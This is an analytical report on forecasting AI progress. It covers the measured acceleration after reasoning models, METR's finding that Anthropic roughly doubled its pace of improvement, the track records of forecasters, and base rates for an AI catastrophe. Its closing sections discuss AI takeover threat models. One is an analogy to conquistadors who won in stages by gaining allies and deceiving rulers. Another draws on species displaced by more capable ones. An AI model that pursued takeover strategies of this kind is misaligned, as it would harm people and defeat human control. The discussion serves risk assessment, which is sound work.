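| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A pace that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
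| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | A pace that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | An infinite score at a finite date |

Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of models released in the next six months and measured the errors. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, continuing to the end of the data. It repeated the test with four ways of selecting the data, such as using only models that set a record or only the main numbered releases. It also dropped observations to see whether another curve would then perform best.

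Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across the three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On any single measure, though, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well. The test is therefore good evidence that the pace was not constant, but much weaker evidence that it rose suddenly rather than gradually.

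The separate lines also had the advantage of hindsight, because it became clear only after o1 that the difference between reasoning models and others mattered. In the summer of 2024 a forecaster could not have drawn the second line, and after o1's release would have needed several more models to estimate its slope meaningfully.

The fourth measure was WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data. A single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like this. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a real break.

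An update in September 2026 gives better evidence of a break. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen in a straight line since o1, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. A steady acceleration should have bent that line upwards over nearly two years, but Claude Fable 5, which held the record in June 2026, scored 162.5, compared with 162.0 on the line.

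The initial jump put the line for reasoning models 4.7 points above the other line in September 2024. That is about nine months of progress at the slower rate, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity. The change in pace matters much more to a forecast than the jump. Extending the slower line from September 2024 to June 2026 gives a predicted score of about 144.

### Did reasoning models cause it?

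The ECI's bend, in April 2024, came five months before o1. Either the date is wrong or something else had already changed.

The estimated date of the change could easily be wrong, because a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to bend near the point where the old and new trends cross. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for other models in September 2024 and rises about 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines meet 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. So even if all the improvement had arrived with o1, a bent line would have dated it months too early.

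However, models without reasoning also sped up. On Epoch AI's scores, the best of them gained only 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then 10 points in the next 11 months or less, with GPT-4.5. The slow year may be partly measurement error, since GPT-4's score could be anywhere from 121 to 130. But if the slow year was real, long reasoning cannot explain all of the acceleration, because these later models did not use it.

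Epoch AI notes that companies made several related changes within a few months. They used more computing power to answer each question, did more reinforcement learning after the main training, and had models write out their reasoning. A company can do more reinforcement learning without having models write out their reasoning, so the extra training may have begun to raise scores before o1 made the approach visible. That explanation seems to me too convenient to accept without data on how companies trained their models in early 2024, which they have mostly kept secret.

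The kind of task that improved is better evidence about the cause. The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and so supply the reward that reinforcement learning needs. We would expect this pattern if the new training was responsible. The ECI may therefore exaggerate how much progress has sped up on work that is harder to check, such as legal advice or managing a team, as Epoch AI also warns.

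Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argued that the acceleration might be temporary because companies were expanding the new methods from a very low starting point. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can spend ten times as much on it and raise the total by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning takes half the budget, another tenfold increase would make the total five and a half times as large. Progress from the cheap early increases should then slow down. The ECI had not slowed by June 2026, which counts against the argument so far, although companies' total budgets were also growing fast. Popst also pointed out that the 2024 acceleration came at least 18 months before AI helped researchers much with programming, so AI doing AI research is unlikely to have caused it.

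Part of a measured acceleration can also come from changes to the test. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), Fabricio Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time horizon test. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a fourfold difference between two models on the old version would become about a 5.3-fold difference on the new one. A forecaster who combined old scores for early models with new scores for later ones could mistake this effect for faster progress. Epoch AI avoided the problem in its April test by using version 1.1 throughout. The estimate of 1.2 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, because it is based on only seven models.

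Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his sample came from METR's time horizon programme. Analyses that reuse METR's data do not independently confirm one another. But the mathematics index and the ECI show the same change, so a fault in METR's test could not explain all of it. The 2024 acceleration was very probably a real structural break in tasks with checkable answers, but there is little evidence that it extended to other tasks.

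### AI doing AI research

A company that uses AI to write its programs and run its experiments may produce better AI sooner, which then helps even more. This loop, often called recursive self-improvement, should keep raising the pace of progress. That would differ from the pattern that followed o1, since a new training method can give a one-time increase in pace.

Evidence on the loop was scarce until METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times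 the earlier pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of these figures.

The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which METR estimated has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only chance variation under one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable ways gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so at the low end, the choice of method adds more uncertainty than chance does.

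Adding models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact. Or its models may be less tailored to benchmarks than its rivals' are, in which case a comparison using all companies understates Anthropic's progress.

Epoch AI's scores for public models also show a smaller change. The record rose by about 15 points a year from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to GPT-5 Pro (October 2025), then by about 18 points a year, or 1.2 times as fast, from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5. This calculation is rough because it uses only three models, and each score could be off by two or three points or more. Such errors could account for the whole difference.

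Much of the case therefore depends on models the public cannot use. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, which scored well above the company's earlier trend. A single model is not enough evidence that the pace has changed, because its lead may have a cause that will not recur. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a level shift, with a single jump at Mythos and the same pace before and after. But he argues that the unreleased models rule this out, because they continued to improve after the jump. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

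Faster growth in training compute can also speed up progress, but Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident it did not explain the acceleration.

AI's share of the speed-up is harder to measure. METR guessed about 80% but called this substantially uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and everything else for about 0.2. METR thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

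One piece of indirect evidence is the amount of code Anthropic produces. The company reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies more than twice the research output per person. A common formula in economics shows how eight can become two:

research output = codeˢ × everything else¹⁻ˢ

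Here s is the importance of code. If s is one third and nothing else changes, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. Kwa assumed that AI-written code is as good and as concise as the old code, and the result depends on this. If half of the new lines are padding, output rises to only about 1.6 times its previous level. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Higher output per researcher also does not necessarily speed up model progress by the same factor, since experiments still need computing power.

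According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. It probably did not dictate the result, because METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions had affected them. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group with the same access might have reached a different figure.

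Anthropic's own estimates were similar. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same document, the company put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The difference between "just below two" and "about two" is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, but it affects how readers see the risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

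Anthropic is therefore probably making faster progress than it was in 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. It is still unclear whether this is a structural break or the start of a steady acceleration. METR's figure compares the average pace before and after October 2025, and either one lasting increase or a pace that is still rising could produce the same average. About a year of data is too little to tell which happened. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That makes a steady acceleration possible but does not show that one has begun. If the analysts chose October 2025 because the scores turned upwards there, the confidence interval is also too narrow, for the same reason that a search for a break needs a stricter threshold.

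The measures may also fail as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities in AI research were becoming harder to measure. When a model can do nearly every task in a test, its score depends on the few that remain, so one faulty task can change the estimate a lot.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

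Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It found that AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

Anthropic may use AI more effectively than Google DeepMind, or it may have had more to gain from it. The measurements also differed. METR compared the growth of a capability index in two periods and then guessed how much of the change came from AI, while Google DeepMind asked whether the whole research process had sped up.

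Finding no significant acceleration is strong evidence against a doubling of the pace but weak evidence against a small speed-up. Suppose an index rises 14 points a year and new models typically land within three points of the trend line, roughly as reasoning models do on the ECI. If the pace doubled, models would be seven points above the old line after six months, a clear departure from the trend. If it rose by 20%, they would be only 1.4 points above the line, well within the usual scatter.

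On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he said it had also helped the company release models faster, but did not claim that the process could run without people.

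Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but that is poor evidence of faster progress, since a company can train several related models together and release them one by one. Epoch AI interpolated between releases in one version of its April test because a busier schedule can look like an acceleration. Kavukcuoglu's remarks are consistent with the October report if AI helped a lot with some tasks but sped up the whole process only modestly, or if most of the gain came after the company finished its assessment. Benchmark scores for the company's next few models could help distinguish these explanations, because they will rise clearly above the earlier trend if the pace has changed a lot.

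## How have forecasters of AI done when the methods changed?

Several groups made numerical forecasts of AI progress before developers changed their methods, and those forecasts can now be checked. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated progress. A survey of people who follow AI closely was nearly right on most benchmarks for 2025, while the scenario AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred.

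### The MATH contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest to forecast AI scores on four benchmarks. Steinhardt's research group had built one of them, MATH, from mathematics competition problems, and the best model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7% on 30 June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) that it was 50.3%.

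The 50.3% result was also far into the upper tail of the ranges the forecasters had given. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where they expected 57.1% and the best model reached about 68%. They did better on the other two benchmarks, which covered video recognition and images altered to fool a model, though progress on the altered images was slower than they expected.

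Luck made the miss on MATH larger, because Google published its record-setting model, Minerva, on the day the forecasts fell due. The platform also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part and later co-wrote AI 2027, thought that even with a better interface the result would very probably have been above the 95th percentile of his forecast. Steinhardt had also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without that restriction. The group put Minerva's score of 50.3% at around the 75th percentile for 2026, four years after Minerva reached it.

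Steinhardt had thought the Hypermind crowd was too bold in predicting a score of just over 50% for 2025. Models reached that score three years earlier than the crowd predicted.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and the developments that might lead to them. Some were superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions, and others were experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). This table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

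| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models raised all four scores, so the outcomes were not independent, and the table is closer to one large miss than to four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation assumes independence.

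The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate across the 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. A simple explanation is that experts expect more progress in their own field than outsiders do, and in AI that happened to be right.

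### Forecasts for 2025

At the turn of 2025, a website called AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year ahead. The 421 who answered were mostly junior people in AI who expected rapid progress. OpenAI had already released o1 and announced o3, its next reasoning model. The results appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

| Measure | Start, including o3 | Median forecast | Result |
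|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 matches human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

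These forecasts were far better than those of 2021 and 2022. They were also easier to make, because they covered only a year and the new training method was already in the data. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on these questions as those who expected it later.

### How AI 2027 has fared

AI 2027 is a test of forecasters who expected AI to do much of the work of AI research, a change of method that had not yet happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened and found that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%. These figures measure speed, not the share of predictions that were correct. At 65% of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario placed at the start of 2027,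 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65) and happen in December 2027. At 75%, it would happen in August 2027.

Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue rate was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, was 1.04 times as fast as the central path from the forecasters' model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve in their published graph, which contained an error.

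The weakest item was the speed-up that AI gives to software research, on which the scenario most depends. The blog Second Thoughts put it at 17% of the predicted level and argued that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures far removed from real-world ability, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, attributes the shortfall partly to its starting point. It had guessed the speed-up for early 2025 before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and it later estimated that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of that year.

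Progress slower than AI 2027 is also a smaller forecasting error than it looks, because the scenario was already faster than the team's median forecasts when they published it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a team member, explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, but his median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and the other members had later medians. The post suggests treating the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast, and most such scenarios should turn out too fast.

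### Four forecasts in a year

The AI Futures Project has kept revising its forecast dates. Until August 2026 it focused on the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In November it switched to a later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.

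| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The December model's forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was three to five years later than that of the model behind AI 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

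The April revision came mostly from METR's data. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new models stayed on the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he reduced this to one year.

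In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways of estimating the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo assumed a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is May 2028. But Anthropic's staff had estimated an uplift of 4 in April, and one estimate based on the staff surveys put the doubling time at about 3.5 months. Those numbers give a wait of only 9 months from April, which is early 2027.

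Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that extrapolating the time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. The agreement is only modestly reassuring, because one person picked the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have leaned towards numbers that confirmed what they already thought.

The November revision was the sharpest, and it rests mainly on METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The forecasters now see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

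Some of their new estimates extend a recent trend and place the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. For another, they took the old model's simulated futures and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027. But the old model gave less than a 4% chance to what seems to have happened, so it may be built wrongly, and selecting its fastest runs keeps any flaws it has. They looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain, since METR called its estimate of AI's share of the acceleration a guess.

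Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a different objection, that METR's report was about automating AI research, while people who expect slow progress mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that outdoes experts in every field. That step may need data from outside AI research that takes time to collect. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's speed-up. The first objection doesn't weaken the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, but it is a good reason to discount the 35 to 65%.

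All the November forecasts are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 under that condition, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the unconditional chance is 45%. The forecasters urge companies to pause, and if companies did, the forecast would go untested.

### Did base rates cause the errors?

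An old or overly broad reference class explains little of the miss on MATH. The benchmark was new and only a couple of models had attempted it, so forecasters had barely any record to use. The most relevant base rate would have been how fast scores rise on other benchmarks after their release. A reader of Steinhardt's post gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader offered this example after the MATH results were known, and it is only one benchmark, but it suggests that a well-chosen base rate would have led to higher forecasts.

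Out-of-date information better explains some of the superforecasters' errors. In the tournament's opening stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, a few points above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters had failed to foresee Minerva, and that the AI experts may have done better simply because they heard about it in time.

The forecasters also missed changes of method, which account for most of the gap on MATH and at the olympiad. Minerva, a large language model given extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its working and took a majority vote among many attempts. The earlier results on MATH used neither technique. Three years later, the models that reached gold at the olympiad were reasoning models, which did not exist when the tournament's participants made their forecasts.

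The AI Futures Project's errors are best described as misjudged timing. Its members foresaw that AI would speed up AI research before there was much sign of it. But they assumed too large a speed-up in early 2025, moved their dates later when the evidence disappointed them, and then moved them earlier three times in 2026. Bio Anchors, a compute-based forecast from 2020, is another case. It estimated how much computing power AGI would need and gave a median date of 2053, which Tom Davidson moved to 2043 by allowing for AI's effect on research. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that the estimates of what AGI would need have held up but that even 2043 now looks late. If both judgements are right, the forecast was wrong about how soon AI would meet those requirements.

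Steinhardt's own forecasts suggest that forecasters can do better by allowing for several improvements without having to know which one will arrive. In July 2022 he published predictions for the following June and listed possible sources of gains on MATH, including larger models, more mathematical training data and better step-by-step working. The best score rose to 69.6%, which his *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) places at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The MMLU result was at the 66th. Most of the sources he listed did contribute, though he had forgotten that larger models would also be trained on more data. The crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Two results over one year are thin evidence for his approach.

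### Would simple extrapolation have done better?

Extending the trend would not have helped on MATH. In 2021 there was no trend to extend, and assuming no change would have given 6.9%, which was even worse than the 12.7% forecast. By July 2022 the trend was very steep, as the odds of solving a problem had risen about 14-fold in under eleven months. Another 14-fold rise would have taken the score to about 93%, but the actual score was 69.6%, closer to the 50.3% that assuming no change would have given. Minerva's jump was mostly a one-time rise, so extending it as a trend repeats the mistake that the latest-change rule makes after a freak year.

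Across the tournament's 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. There was weak evidence that the group's median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. But many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and a no-change rule would have failed on the olympiad. The institute's summary does not give separate scores for the rules on AI questions.

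Extending past trends worked better for some questions in the 2025 survey than for others. Epoch AI thinks that respondents underestimated Cybench partly because they reasoned about how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. They also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. For revenue, many respondents assumed growth of two to three times a year, but tripling even the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Extending the Epoch Capabilities Index at its pace from before reasoning models also gives scores that are far too low.

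### Machines as forecasters

Language models now make forecasts themselves, and Metaculus has repeatedly compared them with professionals. In the last quarter of 2024, 44 bots answered 402 questions about events that had not yet happened, and ten professional forecasters answered 122 of the same ones. Metaculus compares the probabilities that the two sides gave to what happened:

score = average of 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

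A score of −10 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 90% of the probability that the professionals gave it. The results for the best bots in each quarter were:

| Quarter | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

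The professionals beat the bots every time, although the late 2024 result could be chance. The widening gap does not show that the bots got worse, because the intervals overlap and, as Wilson and Bash note, their early 2025 comparison added numerical and multiple-choice questions to the yes-or-no ones. In May 2026 the professionals still led every individual bot on Metaculus's running leaderboard. A straight line through the bots' scores reaches the professionals' level around June 2027, but a change of method could throw off that projection as easily as any other trend in AI.

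Some developers report that their systems already match superforecasters. Most of those results come from questions that were settled before the test, so the answers may have been in the model's training data or search results.

Scientific advances are harder to forecast, because the outcome is often something nobody has done before. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions built from 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when it had to pick the method behind an advance from four options. When it had to propose a method itself, graders gave its answers 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to what the scientists had done. Green's role-players also chose from lists, so this result is a reason to doubt that their success would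 carry over to strategies nobody has listed.

No model was right more than 53% of the time about whether an advance would happen by a given date, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. This is weaker evidence about foresight than it seems, because GPT-5.4 did no better on advances published before its training data ended, which it could have read about. Much of the difficulty must lie in the questions, some of which are real findings slightly altered to make them false.

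One of GPT-5.4's mistakes came from a poorly chosen base rate. The question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of opioid compound strengthens pain relief in mice without worsening the side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no because it judged that so specific a finding was unlikely to appear by then, and it guessed November 2029 instead. The finding appeared in December 2025. GPT-5.4's reasoning would be sound for a hypothesis picked at random, but the question writers had worked from published papers, and about 43% of the answers were yes. The better reference class was therefore questions written in this way.

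All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months and the older GPT-4o by 36 months. The test's design explains some of this, because it included only advances that had happened by March 2026 and the models did not know that. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have predicted dates that were too late on such a test, since it would have given some probability to later dates.

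## Can history give a base rate for an AI catastrophe?

Forecasters can check their predictions of benchmark scores within a few years and learn which reference class they should have used. They can't do this for an AI catastrophe, which here means that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control from people. Neither has happened, so a base rate has to come from other kinds of events, and people who study the question disagree about which kind.

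### Past technologies

Inventions are the obvious class, since AI is one. Several have looked capable of ending humanity, and none has. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), listed the inventions for which he could construct a story that ended in something close to extinction. He then estimated the chance that the next such invention would cause it:

chance of extinction = 0.5 ÷ (number of threatening inventions + 1)

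This is Laplace's rule with half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure added instead of one of each. His figures imply about nine broad categories of threatening invention, which gives 5%, or about 80 single inventions, which gives 0.6%. Laplace's own version gives 9% for the nine categories. The historical record constrains the answer very little, because humanity would have had a 1% chance of surviving all nine even if each had carried a 40% risk of extinction.

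In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also treat AI as a technology, but they look at how fast technologies spread. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea of it as a separate species. They argue that organisations adopt new methods slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They had collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or insurance claims. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They think the risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it, so slow adoption would leave time to notice failures and correct them. They attach no number to this, but in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers a question about readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

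The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that hospitals and courts are the most careful users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. AI companies can also use their own models as soon as they train them. This is a good reply about catastrophe, because a single reckless user could cause one, whereas the average speed of adoption matters for economic growth. Slow adoption elsewhere would still limit how much an AI system could control, so the reference class remains some evidence about how much damage the system could do.

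### Small forces that conquered large states

In the 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argued against a simple model in which an AI system could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined. He pointed to three conquerors of the early 1500s. Afonso de Albuquerque took key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with roughly a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had, and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire with a small force. They conquered in stages, and each victory brought allies for the next battle. Kokotajlo estimated that 98% of Cortés's army was native.

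He chose these cases because they succeeded, so they can't show how often such attempts succeed. When somebody asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Two conquests among 8 to 14 expeditions would give a success rate of 14 to 25%, but most of the failed parties never met an empire. Japan, which faced a large technological gap in the 1850s, modernised and kept its independence.

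Readers also objected that European diseases were the main cause of the conquests. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso, and that even if it cut an empire's strength by 90%, a force that beat an empire 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. One reader thought this understated the effect, because a society that loses nine people in ten also loses its chain of command. Both positions are consistent with the modest claim that being small does not rule out a takeover. The three conquests support that claim, but they don't show how often takeovers happen.

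Pizarro's best-known move was to invite the Inca emperor to a meeting and kidnap him. Some readers thought the Inca lost because they could not have imagined this. Others replied that the Inca understood deception well, and that the Spaniards' advantage was their experience of meeting unfamiliar peoples. Cortés had seized the Aztec emperor about a decade earlier, so the strategy was in the Spaniards' records but not the Inca's. A forecaster with access to both would have given it a reasonable probability.

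### Species displaced by more capable ones

Gorillas now depend on human choices more than on their own, and many people who worry about AI expect humans to end up in the gorillas' position. Freitas-Groff asked how often species die out after a more capable one appears, and his answers differ enormously:

| What he measured | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Genera of large animals that died out after humans arrived | 67% |
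| Species of large animals that died out after humans arrived | 50% |
| The same species, averaged over the eight great apes | 6.25% |
| The same species, averaged over 450 primates | 0.11% |
| Added risk to an island bird species from each introduced predatory mammal | 0.58% |
| Added risk to an island bird species from each introduced plant-eating mammal | 0% |

The second, third and fourth rows describe the same extinctions. Freitas-Groff divides by eight because other great apes are intelligent too and, as far as he knows, have driven nothing extinct. Someone who thinks only humans count as a new kind of intelligence would not divide at all. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher he quotes, similarly argues that greater intelligence does not always bring control, since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

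He also had to decide how fast an AI system would act. Humans took tens of thousands of years to kill off the large animals, so an AI system acting at a biological pace would do almost nothing in the first fifty years. If the pace depends on the amount of computation, the whole process could fit within fifty years. He gave weight to both assumptions.

### How the averaging changes the answer

To combine such different figures, Freitas-Groff calculated two kinds of average. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number. The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p):

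combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

For three of the table's estimates, 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%, the arithmetic mean is 18.8%, while the geometric method gives 4.0%. Adding the row with 0% lowers the arithmetic mean to 14.1%, but it lowers the geometric result to zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Freitas-Groff therefore replaces each zero with the next lowest estimate, here 0.11%, which gives 1.7%. Replacing the zero with one in 100,000 would give 0.5%.

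His weighted results for the first fifty years of superhuman AI are below. The last row also includes a class based on recorded AI accidents, which he considers uninformative because so few have killed anyone.

| Reference class | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species displaced by more capable ones | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
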